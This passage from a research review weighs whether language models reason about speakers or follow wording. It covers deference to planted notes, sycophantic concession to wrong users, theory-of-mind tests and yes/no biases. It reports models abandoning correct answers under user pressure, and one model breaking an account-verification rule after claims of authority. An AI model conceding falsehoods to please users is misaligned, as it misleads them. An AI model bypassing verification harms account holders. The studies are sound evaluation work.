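The speaker account predicts that changing only the source of a message will change its effect. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (Ni, 2026) tested this on Qwen3.5-27B, using 300 exam questions that the model reliably answered correctly. Each prompt contained a note recommending a wrong answer, such as "Note from the session organiser: The answer is B." Other versions attributed the note to another participant or to a named professor of the subject. Some added a persuasive but false argument.

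Compared with a note from another participant, a note from a professor or an organiser raised the error rate by about 10 percentage points, or by about 25 when it came with an argument. The effects of the two authorities differed by less than two points. This similarity is consistent with reasoning about sources, since a professor should know the subject and an organiser may have the answer key.

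However, the source effect was no longer statistically reliable in an independently written version of the prompt, which used phrases such as "The person running this session says", although it was in the same direction. Confident phrasing still had a reliable effect. If the model were responding to who was speaking, a paraphrase of the label should have had about the same effect as the original.

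Moving the note also had large effects, although its author and content stayed the same. A bare note caused errors 10.9% of the time at the end of the system message (the developer's instructions at the start of a prompt) and 21.7% of the time after the answer options. A note with a false argument instead caused fewer errors after the options (40.4%) than just before the question (67.2%). The speaker account doesn't predict these effects. A model could weigh its sources and also be sensitive to order, but then the source would be only one of several influences of similar size.

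Ni also tested whether the model defends an answer more strongly when the answer is its own, using 100 questions that the model got right only some of the time. After a bare note in which another participant gave a wrong answer, 27.6% of the model's correct answers became wrong. Replaying the model's own earlier working before the note reduced this effect by 22.3 points, and presenting the identical text as another participant's solution reduced it by 22.2. The working protected the answer regardless of who had supposedly written it, as we would expect if the model judged the argument on its merits. But it also protected wrong answers, which a bare note with the right answer corrected 80% of the time without the replay and 23% of the time with it.

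All of this evidence comes from one model, and models differ widely in how much they defer. Ni cites an earlier comparison in which a note from a "verified source" overturned 45% of this model's correct answers but under 1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

Exam questions have right answers, so some sources deserve more trust than others. Moral dilemmas largely remove that reason for favoring a source. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) gave eight models 78 dilemmas to judge on a seven-point scale. They then repeated each dilemma with a planted position that the model had not preferred, describing it as the previous answer of the model itself, the user or another AI. For the three models with the strongest effects, the table shows how often the planted position became more likely than the model's original choice.

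| Model | The model's own | The user's | Another AI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% |
| Qwen-2.5 (7B) | 100% | 100% | 61% |

GPT-4o adopted a position over twice as often when it was attributed to the user as when it was attributed to another AI, although the wording was identical and neither source offered any facts. That fits a model that gives weight to what the user wants. In the five other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap between the model's "own" view and another AI's shrank to between 5 and 27 points. Wang and Koch connect the decline to training against sycophancy. If they are right, a small source effect in a recent model doesn't show that the model can't tell sources apart.

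Wang and Koch then tested which words produced the effect. The prompts that attributed a position to the model had introduced it with "Note that your previous answer was", so the researchers removed "Note that" and "your" separately. Across the four models they tested, removing "your" reliably reduced adoption of the position, while removing "Note that" did not. They conclude that the possessive is responsible for the effect. This does not by itself support the wording account, because "your" identifies whose answer it was, and removing it also changes the stated source.

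GPT-4o's individual results are harder to explain with the speaker account. It adopted the planted view 80.6% of the time with both phrases and 24.2% of the time with "your" alone. Including "Note that" more than tripled the rate, even though the phrase doesn't indicate who held the view. Qwen-3.7-Max's rates were similar, as the speaker account predicts, at 32.5% with both phrases and 35.8% with "your" alone. This part of the experiment used only 20 dilemmas.

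The source also stopped mattering once a model had changed its position. When Wang and Koch argued for the original choice again, GPT-4o kept the planted view about 24% of the time, no matter who it was attributed to.

### Users who are right and users who are wrong

A model that reasons well about speakers should give way to users who have found a real mistake and resist users who are simply pushing. A single rate of giving way can't show whether it does, because a stubborn model resists both. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, therefore challenged seven models on questions they had answered correctly and on questions they had answered wrongly, with the same kinds of pressure in both cases. If H is the rate of conceding to a user who is right and F the rate of conceding to one who is wrong, then

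d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. The first number, d′, measures how well the model discriminates between the two kinds of user. The second, c, measures its overall reluctance to concede. A model that concedes to 80% of right users and 20% of wrong ones has a d′ of 1.68 and a c of 0. One that concedes to 95% and 90% has a d′ of only 0.36 and a c of −1.46, because it gives way to nearly everyone.

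OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Luna Pro discriminated best, with d′ between 1.5 and 1.8, and conceded to wrong users at most 25% of the time. DeepSeek-V3.2 and three small Ministral models had d′ below 0.9. Llama 3.3 70B conceded to wrong users 96 to 100% of the time, but changed only 4% of its correct answers when the user merely asked it to double-check.

A model could tell right users from wrong ones without thinking about the user. It might take any objection as a prompt to redo the problem, and concede only if it finds a mistake. The models' responses to different kinds of pressure are more telling. Some users named a textbook that the model couldn't consult. Five of the seven models conceded more readily to these users than to users who simply disagreed, and four became worse at telling right users from wrong ones. A careful listener would give little weight to a stranger's reference that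 they couldn't check.

More forceful wording made concessions reliably more likely in only one model, Ministral 14B. The two GPT-6 models conceded less often when the wording was more forceful. This result fits the view that models reason about the speaker, since a listener might well grow suspicious of someone who pushes harder without giving reasons. It would also fit if the models had learned in training to associate pushy language with attempts to mislead them.

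Telling the models to be more careful mostly changed c, their overall readiness to concede. One instruction was to recheck when a user offered only their own word, and to change the answer only if the recheck supported it. When users claimed authority, this cut Llama's concessions to wrong users from 97% to 11%, but it also cut its concessions to right users from 99% to 38%. GPT-6 Luna also conceded less to both kinds of user and was no better at telling them apart than before.

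How far a model trusts a user also depends on the task. Basta and colleagues had the same models act as customer-support agents whose rules allowed account changes only for verified users. Llama, which had abandoned nearly every correct answer, never changed an account without verification in 960 conversations. Neither did four other models. The smallest, Ministral 3B, broke the rule in 58 of 672 conversations, and 45 of those violations followed a claim of authority. Having a stated rule seems to have helped the models resist users more than knowing the right answer did.

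### Scores on theory-of-mind tests

All versions of the speaker account assume that models can attribute mental states to people, and standard tests now give little reason to doubt this. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) uses a set of tests on which most models scored below children aged 7 to 10 in 2023. The set includes false-belief stories, stories about lies, sarcasm and double bluffs, and questions about what one character thinks another believes. GPT-5, Claude and DeepSeek R1 answered every false-belief question correctly, and GPT-5 made only one partial mistake across the whole set.

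But models may have seen many such stories in training, and a reader can often answer questions about them without simulating anyone's thoughts. Strategic games are harder to play well from memory, because the opponent reacts to each move. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested models and people on an inspection game, in which an employee chooses each round whether to work or shirk and an employer chooses whether to inspect. The models and people played the employee against an algorithm that anticipated how they would respond to its choices. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did, and it outperformed them in a version of rock-paper-scissors. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.0 Flash earned much less than people in the inspection game.

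When Sohail and colleagues had these three weaker models predict the employer's choice before acting, all three earned more, and GPT-4.1 caught up with people. Only GPT-4.1 predicted better than chance, though, which makes it harder to read the gains as a dormant ability to think about an opponent. Gemini's average payoff rose from 14.2 to 22.4 even though its predictions were worse than chance, so accurate predictions can't explain its gain. Groups that switched between working and shirking more often also tended to earn more, which suggests that some of the benefit came from being less repetitive.

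De Haan and colleagues wrote new versions of the altered false-belief stories that earlier models had failed, to make the test harder to pass from memory. In one, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and writes "nike shoes" on it himself. Without its reasoning mode, Claude answered that Jake would believe the box held shoes, then corrected itself when the researchers asked why. On ten of the 14 stories, Claude scored 100% with reasoning and 70% without it.

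In the other four, either the container was transparent or the object sat on top of something in plain view, so the character could see the truth. GPT-5 got half marks on two of them, and every other model scored zero on all four.

De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more robust by helping them reach answers already within their ability, but does not add a new kind of social reasoning. They suggest that the four hardest stories require the reader to picture the scene.

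However, robustness is a property of a model's answers, and the speaker and wording accounts disagree about how the model reaches them. The researchers say they treat acting as if one has a skill as equivalent to having it, which leaves that question open. They also acknowledge that the written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced the answer, so it can't settle the question either. In one of the stories Claude got wrong, it called the problem a "classic false belief task" in its reasoning and gave the classic answer, although the moved flower was in full view. Claude may have failed to picture the room, or it may have recognised a familiar test and stopped looking at the details.

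De Haan and colleagues reproduce some older benchmark results that raise the same doubt. The results come from a reworded set of false-belief stories that also includes characters whose beliefs are true. OpenAI's o3-mini answered questions about the stories at three levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | False beliefs correct | True beliefs correct | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
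| Medium | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
| High | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |

With more reasoning, o3-mini became almost perfect on false beliefs and much worse on true ones, so its average hardly changed. It more often answered as if a character was mistaken, but it got no better at identifying which characters were. The larger o1 didn't follow this trend. Its score on true beliefs rose from 37% to 49% at high reasoning effort, but this was still far below its 97% on false beliefs, although both depend on tracking what the character has seen.

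## The case that models follow the wording

o3-mini may have scored as it did because it had learned that characters in false-belief stories are usually wrong. The strongest form of the wording account explains perspective effects in the same way, as the model reproducing the continuations that tend to follow phrases such as "James thinks" and "I believe" in ordinary text.

### How a model could learn the pattern

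Training pushes a model to give each possible next word a probability that matches how often that word comes next. Suppose, with invented figures, that in stories where someone has moved a book, the words "thinks the book is in the" are followed by the book's old location 60% of the time, and "goes to get the book from the" 20% of the time. A model that uses only these phrases predicts best by giving the old location a probability of 0.6 after the first and 0.2 after the second. The odds of the old location are then six times as high after the first phrase (1.5 versus 0.25), whether or not the character saw the book being moved.

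*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) compares "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store" with "Alex knows that Bo went to the store". A speaker who is sure that Bo went would normally choose "knows". A speaker who is unsure, or who knows that Bo stayed at home, would use "thinks". These choices give good reason to expect "thinks" to be associated with false claims in text, and a model can learn that association without representing the people who made the choices.

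Using the cue still requires some understanding of the story. Trott and colleagues point out that a model can treat "thinks" as a sign of falsehood only if it also has an estimate of what is true. To complete "Sean thinks the book is in the" with the wrong place, it has to have kept track of the right one. Under the wording account, then, a model may follow the facts of a story, but its answer doesn't come from a representation of what Sean saw.

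People use "I think" differently from "Sean thinks". *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* describes how young children say "I think it's a dog" to mean that maybe it's a dog. Some researchers argue that "I think" works like an adverb for these children and doesn't explicitly refer to a mind. Children start reporting other people's thoughts later, at around three, and do it less often.

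If adult writing has a similar split, the wording account can explain the KaBLE results. "James believes that p" often introduces a falsehood, so the model reports the belief even when p is false. "I believe that p" is a cautious way of asserting p, and people tend to correct false assertions in conversation. When p is a debatable opinion, the usual reply is friendlier, which would produce the agreement that Dubois and colleagues measured. Neither response requires the model to represent the user. But this remains a conjecture until someone counts how often "I believe" comes before corrections and friendly replies in the conversations that models learn from. Without such counts, the wording account is as flexible as the inferred-request explanation, because one could explain any reply by assuming a suitable pattern in the training text.

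Children also make a mistake that resembles the KaBLE error. Three-year-olds hear that a woman said she found her slipper, but that it was really a mouse. When asked what the woman said she found, they consistently answer "mouse". They have already heard the answer, so the question arguably requires no mind-reading, yet they say what she really found instead of what she said. The parallel is only partial because the children fail on a third-person report, where models do well.

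Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, found more direct evidence that models tie the form of a sentence to its content. The models learned to associate recurring sequences of parts of speech with particular subject areas, and this association could override what a prompt meant. The problem appeared in GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick as well as in smaller models.

### Altered false-belief stories

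In early 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 passed false-belief tasks about as well as nine-year-old children. Ullman responded with *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), which made small changes to two of Kosinski's stories. In the first story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". In the second, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box. In the original versions, GPT-3.5 had assigned a probability of 98 to 99% to the right answers, "chocolate" and "basket", when completing a sentence about what the character believed.

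Each of Ullman's changes removes the character's reason for being mistaken, so "chocolate" and "basket" become wrong answers. The table gives the probability that GPT-3.5 still assigned to them. The first column of figures is for endings that state a belief, and the second is for endings about what Sam loves eating or where the character will look for the cat.

| Change to the story | "Believes" or "thinks" | "Loves eating" or "will look for" |
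|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% | 36% |
| Sam can't read | 98% | 78% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her about the popcorn | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% | 63% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% | 90% |
| The cat is on the containers, not in them | 97% | 74% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | 97% | 94% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% | 54% |

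GPT-3.5 preferred the wrong answer in 15 of the 16 cases. The error in the last row is the hardest to excuse, because Mark put the cat in the box himself. Ullman suggests that a model relying on a familiar pattern, in which people look for things in the wrong place, would give the same answer for Mark as for John.

In every row, the wrong answer was also more likely after "believes" or "thinks" than after the other ending. The comparison isn't clean, because the two endings ask somewhat different questions, but the pattern is what one would expect if belief verbs were a cue to falsehood. Even spacing made a difference. Ullman first reported that GPT-3.5 got both questions about the transparent bag wrong, then corrected the second result. An extra space before one sentence had apparently changed the preferred answer from popcorn to chocolate.

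Ullman argues that such failures should outweigh a high average score, just as failing to multiply 213 by 261 would show that a machine had only memorised small products. Ullman also declined to publish a systematic way of generating altered stories, because a model trained on them could pass without anyone finding out what it had learned.

In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) applied the same kinds of change to many more stories. On the original stories about moved objects, GPT-4 answered 97.5% of belief questions correctly. It scored 0% both when the containers were transparent and when the object was on a container instead of in it. An older OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, scored 66.7% and 71.4% on the same two changes. Shapira and colleagues concluded that the models relied on shallow heuristics and lacked a robust theory of mind.

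The drop from the older model to GPT-4 looks like a learned pattern growing stronger, but it may not mean the older model understood more. The right answer in these altered stories is always the object's real location, so a model that ignored the characters and reported where things were would get them all right.

Shapira and colleagues offer two explanations for the failures. The first is that people seldom write down the obvious. A story in which someone finds a cat where they expected it is dull, so surprises are over-represented in the text models learn from. This fits the wording account. The second is that training models to be helpful makes them treat every detail of a prompt as important, including a label that no longer matters. This is closer to the speaker account, because assuming that a writer mentioned the label for a reason is an inference about the writer.

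### Repairing the altered stories

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are old models. De Haan and colleagues found that newer models with a reasoning mode are more robust, though they still failed on stories with transparent containers. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2025) investigated why models fail on such stories. Their method, SCALPEL, makes small changes to a story the model got wrong, each spelling out one missing inference, to see which change leads the model to answer correctly.

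In one of the 14 stories, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam". She reads the label and is delighted to have found the container. The model has to choose whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. The right answer is ice cream, because she can see it. Each model answered each version 20 times, and guessing would score 50%.

| What the story says | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
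| The container is transparent | 22% | 20% |
| The container is "see-through" | 19% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 19% | 20% |
| She looks at the container, then reads the label | 33% | 36% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She also recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| She also visualises what is inside | not tested | 56% |
| She also recognises what the label says | not tested | 27% |

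Explaining transparency made no difference. Saying that Anna looked at the container helped a little, and saying that she recognised its contents raised GPT-4 to 90%. The last two rows are controls. The "visualises" version also mentions Anna's mind and the contents, and the label version adds just as much text, but neither helped nearly as much.

Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was doing more than matching patterns. Their repaired story is no more like the standard false-belief stories than the broken one was, so a model that relied only on resemblance to those stories shouldn't have improved. They also conclude that GPT-4's abilities were less robust than people's, since a person who understands minds can work out that someone looking at ice cream will recognise it.

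Stating the physical fact that anyone could see inside the container had no effect, but stating what Anna recognised had a large one. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) discusses this research and describes the missing steps as implications about how the world works, which doesn't fit these results very well.

The wording account can also explain the 90%. "Recognises what is inside" implies that the thing Anna recognises is really there, much as "knows" would, and a model could have learned that true contents tend to follow such phrases. The controls weaken this explanation but don't rule it out, because neither pairs the contents with a verb that implies she is right.

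### "Thinks" and "looks for" in 41 models

Trott and colleagues gave 41 open-weight models 192 passages, in which each story appears in matching versions with and without "thinks". These versions provide the controls needed to isolate the verb's effect, which Ullman's stories lacked.

To measure sensitivity to false beliefs, the researchers recorded each model's log-odds for the old place over the new one. They then predicted these log-odds from the features of the passages, once with the character's knowledge included and once without it. They counted a model as sensitive if including the character's knowledge significantly improved the prediction, after correcting for 41 tests.

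Fourteen of the 41 models (34%) passed. All 14 correctly shifted towards the new place when the character had seen the move. Average accuracy was only 56.4%, against 50% for guessing, and the best models matched GPT-3's earlier 74.5%. Each tenfold increase in a model's number of parameters added about 8 percentage points. In a separate test of seven larger models, all were sensitive to whether the character had seen the move, but none was more accurate than the best of the 41.

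The verb also had a large effect. For the median model, the odds of choosing the old place were about 2.9 times as high after "thinks" as after endings such as "looks for the book in the", compared with about 2.8 times for people. The effect tended to be stronger in larger models.

The character's knowledge affected people's answers more than those of any of the 41 models. *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* explains that if a model's word probabilities accounted for everything people do on the task, exposure to language might be enough to produce the human ability. But if the character's knowledge still helps to predict people's answers after accounting for those probabilities, people are probably using something more. Trott and colleagues found that it did help, whichever model supplied the probabilities. The statistics of language could therefore be enough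 to explain how people respond to "thinks", but these models didn't capture how people respond to what a character has seen.

The verb effect is harder to interpret because some of the endings without "thinks" say that the character "goes to get the wine from the". A person can only get wine from where it is, so this phrase may favour the real location. The comparison shows that wording matters, but some of the difference may come from "get" rather than from an association between "thinks" and falsehood.

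### The verb at successive stages of training

In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott ran the same passages through copies of models saved at different points in training. They used two model families with public copies of this kind, OLMo 2 (trained on 4 to 5 trillion tokens) and Pythia (trained on about 300 billion). Pythia models of every size stayed at chance, as did the smallest OLMo 2 model. The OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters improved late in training.

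Late in its initial training, the larger of these two models suddenly became less accurate on passages where the character had watched the move and the ending said "thinks". These should be the easiest passages, because the character knows everything the reader knows. Further training as an assistant made the model better at false-belief passages without "thinks", but the verb still influenced its answers.

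Rivière and colleagues then asked about the character who had moved the object, much as Ullman had asked about Mark. In one story, David puts wine in the garage and Marta moves it to the fridge. Marta knows where the wine is, but after "Marta thinks the wine is in the", the 13-billion-parameter model tended to favour the old place. This tendency was stronger when David hadn't seen the move, although David's ignorance has nothing to do with what Marta believes. The verb "thinks" had a larger effect than David's ignorance, at 3.19 compared with 1.35 on a scale where each unit doubles the odds.

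The model had most of the information it needed. It could usually complete sentences about where the object was at the start and end of the story and who had moved it, though it was poor at naming who had originally placed it. If a model can state that Marta moved the wine to the fridge but completes "Marta thinks" with the garage, it doesn't seem to be working out her belief from what she did. This is probably the best single piece of evidence for the wording account.

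Kouwenhoven and colleagues found the same pattern in 17 models and tested its cause in a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2. They computed the difference between the model's internal activations for endings with and without "thinks", then added this difference while the model read a story they had not used to compute it. When they added it to endings without the verb, accuracy rose for false beliefs and fell for true ones. Subtracting it had the opposite effect. So some internal difference between the two endings affects the model's answers, though the computed difference would also include any effect of "goes to get".

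OLMo 2's training data is public, so the researchers could also check that it didn't contain these passages. The model must have picked up a more general habit instead of memorising the answers. Across the 17 models, training for reasoning made the verb effect stronger. However, the researchers measured the probability of the next word directly, so the reasoning models couldn't write anything out first.

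### More than one influence on an answer

A verb effect doesn't rule out reasoning about minds, as Kouwenhoven and colleagues say. Their results for OLMo 2 at the end of its initial training show both influences. The table shows how often each model chose the old place, calculated from their accuracy figures.

| Model size (parameters) | Ending | Character missed the move | Character saw the move | Difference |
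|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | "thinks" | 56% | 31% | 25 points |
| | "goes to get" | 4% | 0% | 4 points |
| 13 billion | "thinks" | 94% | 81% | 13 points |
| | "goes to get" | 54% | 10% | 44 points |
| 32 billion | "thinks" | 98% | 65% | 33 points |
| | "goes to get" | 83% | 25% | 58 points |

The two larger models responded strongly to what the character had seen, at least when the ending didn't say "thinks". If only the verb mattered, the last column would contain only zeros. With "thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model chose the old place so often that its sensitivity to the character's knowledge almost disappeared. A test that used only those endings and only false beliefs would make the model look nearly perfect.

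The verb effect could even come from reasoning about a speaker, but that speaker would be the narrator, not the character. A reader who sees "Alex thinks" may infer that Alex is probably wrong, because the narrator could have said "knows". People may be doing this when they show the effect. But a reader should drop this inference when the narrator has just said that the character watched the move, and the 13-billion-parameter model rarely did.

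Failures on altered stories are also weaker evidence than they first seemed, because people make some of the same mistakes. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, gave altered stories like Ullman's to 757 people, who failed on half of the alterations. Failing an altered story therefore doesn't prove that the reader has no theory of mind.

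Almost all of this evidence concerns characters in stories and the third person. The KaBLE variants do involve the user, but their results are mixed. Adding "really" lowered accuracy, as a surface cue might, but adding that Mary "does not believe" the claim raised it. Nguyen and Salim provide a closer test because they kept the user and the claim the same and changed only the verb after "I". This greatly changed how much worse models did on false claims than on true ones.

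## Changing the wording or the answer options while the speaker stays the same

Changing the belief verb while keeping the user and the claim the same can test the two accounts. Verbs that describe nearly the same state of mind should give similar results if the model reasons about the speaker's perspective, but different results if it responds to the wording.

KaBLE suits this test because the correct answer is Yes whichever verb the speaker uses. Saying "I suppose that p" answers the question "Do I suppose that p?" just as fully as saying "I am certain that p" answers "Am I certain that p?"

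### Eighteen ways to state a belief

Nguyen and Salim put 18 expressions into this question, each with all of KaBLE's true and false claims. They tested ten open-weight models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with between 3 and 70 billion parameters. On average, accuracy was higher on true claims than on false ones by 28 points for "I believe", 49 for "I am certain" and 50 for "I vaguely remember". For "I seriously doubt", it was 14 points lower on true claims.

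So the size of the failure depends heavily on the verb, as the wording account predicts. But these verbs don't all describe the same state of mind, so we would expect some of the differences even from a reader who understands the verbs.

"Remember", like "know", is factive. Canada adopted the dollar in 1858, so nobody can remember it happening in 1958, though someone may think they do. A careful reader could therefore answer No to "Do I vaguely remember that?" when the claim is false. Nguyen and Salim count only Yes as correct, so some of the 50 points may come from models reading the verb properly.

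The reversed gap for "seriously doubt" suggests that the models were judging whether the user was right. A user who doubts a true claim is wrong, so the models would answer No. Nguyen and Salim describe the models as answering whether the claim is true, but then they would say Yes to true claims and No to false ones, and the gap would be positive for every expression. Judging whether the user is right requires combining the fact with the direction of the user's attitude, which takes more than reacting to a false statement. The models also did poorly on this version, with 54% accuracy on true claims and 69% on false ones, so some of the errors may be ordinary confusion over negative wording.

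Six of the expressions had the form "I am X% confident". In the five largest models, accuracy stayed at 73% or higher on both true and false claims from 0% to 80% confidence. At 100%, accuracy on false claims fell by 18 to 48 points, while accuracy on true claims changed by less than 5 points. Models also did badly on false claims after "I am certain", which means nearly the same as "I am 100% confident" despite the different wording. This favours the speaker account, but the steady accuracy below 100% fits it less well. A user who is 0% confident in a false claim is right and one who is 80% confident is mostly wrong, so a model that was judging the user should have treated them differently.

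### Telling the model which question to answer

To see what the models did before answering, Nguyen and Salim had another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, sort 9,000 of their written-out responses by main strategy. In 42.9% of them, the main strategy was to check whether the claim was true. When the claim was false, these responses reached the right answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the other responses. This correlation doesn't show that fact-checking caused the errors, because something in the prompt could have led to both.

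They therefore added one of three instructions to the prompt. The first told the model that its "job is not fact checking" and that it should answer the question about the user's stated belief. The second said it could check facts before answering but didn't have to, and the third told it to check them first. The table gives accuracy on true claims, then on false claims, averaged over the ten models.

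| Expression | No instruction | Must check | May check | Must not check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "believe", "think", "suppose", "am certain" | 86.2 / 48.3 | 84.4 / 37.2 | 87.1 / 56.8 | 94.5 / 80.7 |
| "vaguely remember" | 83.2 / 33.4 | 83.2 / 25.0 | 81.6 / 39.3 | 89.1 / 62.0 |
| "am 80% confident" | 79.0 / 57.0 | 71.8 / 36.0 | 79.1 / 59.1 | 90.0 / 81.5 |
| "seriously doubt" | 54.4 / 69.1 | 43.6 / 61.2 | 62.6 / 72.0 | 78.1 / 80.6 |

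The first-person failure is much smaller when the prompt rules out fact-checking. For the four plain belief expressions, the gap between true and false claims drops from about 38 points to 14. For "believe" alone, average accuracy on false claims rises from about 62% to 93%. One of the worst models, Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, improves from 33% to 96%. These models could already report a user's false belief, but something about the ordinary prompt prevented them from doing so.

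One possibility is that the ordinary prompt is ambiguous. The question is odd, and KaBLE's standard prompt also tells the model to choose "the most accurate option", which could be read as a request for a fact-check. The instruction removes this ambiguity, so a model trying to work out what the user wants should then answer correctly.

The instruction is also a cue, however, because it contains the phrase "the user's stated belief". A model could have learned that questions framed this way usually take the answer given in the text. Or it might have learned only to say Yes more often, which would look the same as better understanding because the right answer is always Yes. Nguyen and Salim suggest a question that would detect this, "I believe X. Do I not believe X?", but leave it for later work.

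The two other instructions also describe the question as one about the user's stated belief. If the models had only lacked that description, all three instructions should have raised accuracy. The instruction that allowed checking facts raised accuracy on false claims by 8.5 points for the plain belief expressions and by only 2 for "am 80% confident". The one that required checking facts lowered accuracy on false claims in every row.

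A person given that instruction could look up the claim, find that it is false, and still answer that the user believes it. The models often base their answer on the result of the check instead. The fact-check probably interferes with the answer even when the request is clear, in which case misjudging what the user wants can't be the whole cause of the failure. A defender of the speaker account could reply that nobody asks for a fact-check unless the facts matter, so the models were right to use the result, but the sentence that asks for the check also states the question.

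Nguyen and Salim tested only the first person, so their results don't show whether the instruction closes the gap between "I" and "James" or raises accuracy for both.

They also looked for the interference inside the models. Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it processes a new one. In all ten models, the last token of the prompt gave the claim a larger share of its attention when the model went on to get a false-belief question wrong. The difference was statistically reliable in nine of them, even after allowing for the length of the claim. To test whether this attention causes errors, the researchers weakened it while the model wrote its answer. Each attention score s from an answer token to a claim token became

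s′ = s + α, with α below zero.

The model then exponentiates the scores to get weights, so α = −2 cuts the claim's weight relative to other tokens to e^−2, or about 14%, of what it was. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy on users' false beliefs from 59% to 71%. Accuracy on "Is it true that p?" for false claims, where the right answer is No, fell only from 83% to 80%, so the gain did not come simply from answering Yes more often. But none of the other nine models clearly improved, and Llama 3.2 3B got worse. The result for Llama 3.1 8B is consistent with either account, because it concerns how a fact-check affects the answer, not why the model carries one out.

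### Letters, positions and the word "yes"

The correct answer in KaBLE is always "(A) Yes", so a model's preference for a letter, position or word could raise or lower its score, regardless of how it interpreted the user.

The position of the correct answer matters less than it used to. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the correct answer to exam questions from (A) to (D) and compared each model's scores at its best and worst positions. When the models answered directly, the difference was 15.3 points for the small Qwen3-1.7B, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Asking the models to think step by step cut the difference to 5.1 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 1.5 for DeepSeek-V4 but left it unchanged for GPT-5.2. Reasoning mode nearly eliminated the difference in DeepSeek-V3.2.

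Nguyen and Salim checked for the same problem by putting Yes in each of the three answer positions. Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B confirmed false beliefs 33%, 35% and 36% of the time. All ten models did worse on false claims than on true ones wherever Yes appeared, so a preference for (A), or an aversion to it, doesn't explain the failure.

*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) found that language models were more likely to reject an answer about a legal text when a yes/no question proposed it, whereas people filling in surveys tend to agree with whatever a question proposes. The neutral version of a question offered two answers, such as "Valid" and "Void", and the yes/no version asked whether the clause was valid. Across the English texts, GPT-4o chose the second answer 37% of the time in the neutral version and answered No 63% of the time in the yes/no version. The four other models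 shifted the same way.

Braun concludes that models favour the word "no" whatever it means, but the counts from another version look more like a readiness to reject the claim in the question. In that version, the question was "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", so a model had to say Yes to reject the first-named answer. GPT-4o did so 57% of the time, and the other four models also rejected that answer more often than in the neutral version.

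Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these tendencies by asking ten models to judge moral dilemmas and independently varying whether the question used "approve" or "oppose", whether Yes or No came first, and whether neutral labels such as A and B replaced those words. Each bias could range from −1 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had an overall bias of −0.91 against Yes, of which −0.70 came from the word and −0.21 from its position. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning had an overall bias of just −0.08, but it also had a bias of 0.42 towards whichever answer affirmed the proposal, which only the neutral labels revealed. Outside moral questions, *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) also reports that some models lean strongly towards Yes and others strongly towards No.

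These habits can coexist with a stable judgement. Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, had eight models judge the same moral stories in six languages, sometimes in a free sentence and sometimes by choosing a letter that stood for a full statement. A typical model's scores for the stories correlated at 0.92 between the two formats. Yet on plain yes/no questions, every model leaned towards "no" in every language. When choosing between statements, the models leaned slightly towards the second one listed and towards the one that repeated the question's term.

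KaBLE offers the same answer options for "I" and "James", so a fixed lean towards No can't create a perspective effect, but it can make one look larger. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model's log-odds of Yes over No are 3 for James's false belief and 0.5 for the user's. The model would say Yes 95% of the time for James and 62% for the user, a gap of 33 points. A lean towards No that subtracts 1 from both log-odds gives 88% and 38%, a gap of 50 points. The same lean lowers the percentage more for the user because the model was already closer to undecided there. Differences between models in the size of the percentage-point gap therefore partly reflect how each model treats the words "yes" and "no".

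### The pull of "Unknown"

KaBLE also has the option "Undeterminable", and such an option can lower accuracy even when every question has a definite answer. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 1,000 logic puzzles in which a conclusion was either true or false. Adding the option "Unknown" lowered accuracy by 19.8 points on average, and the models chose it for 34.5% of the puzzles. Adding the same option to exam questions with four options lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points.

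Ling and colleagues then changed the option in several ways:

- Renaming it "Indeterminate" or "I don't know" made no reliable difference.
- Replacing it with an unrelated word, "Triangular" or "Cerulean", changed how often models chose it by at most 6.2 points.
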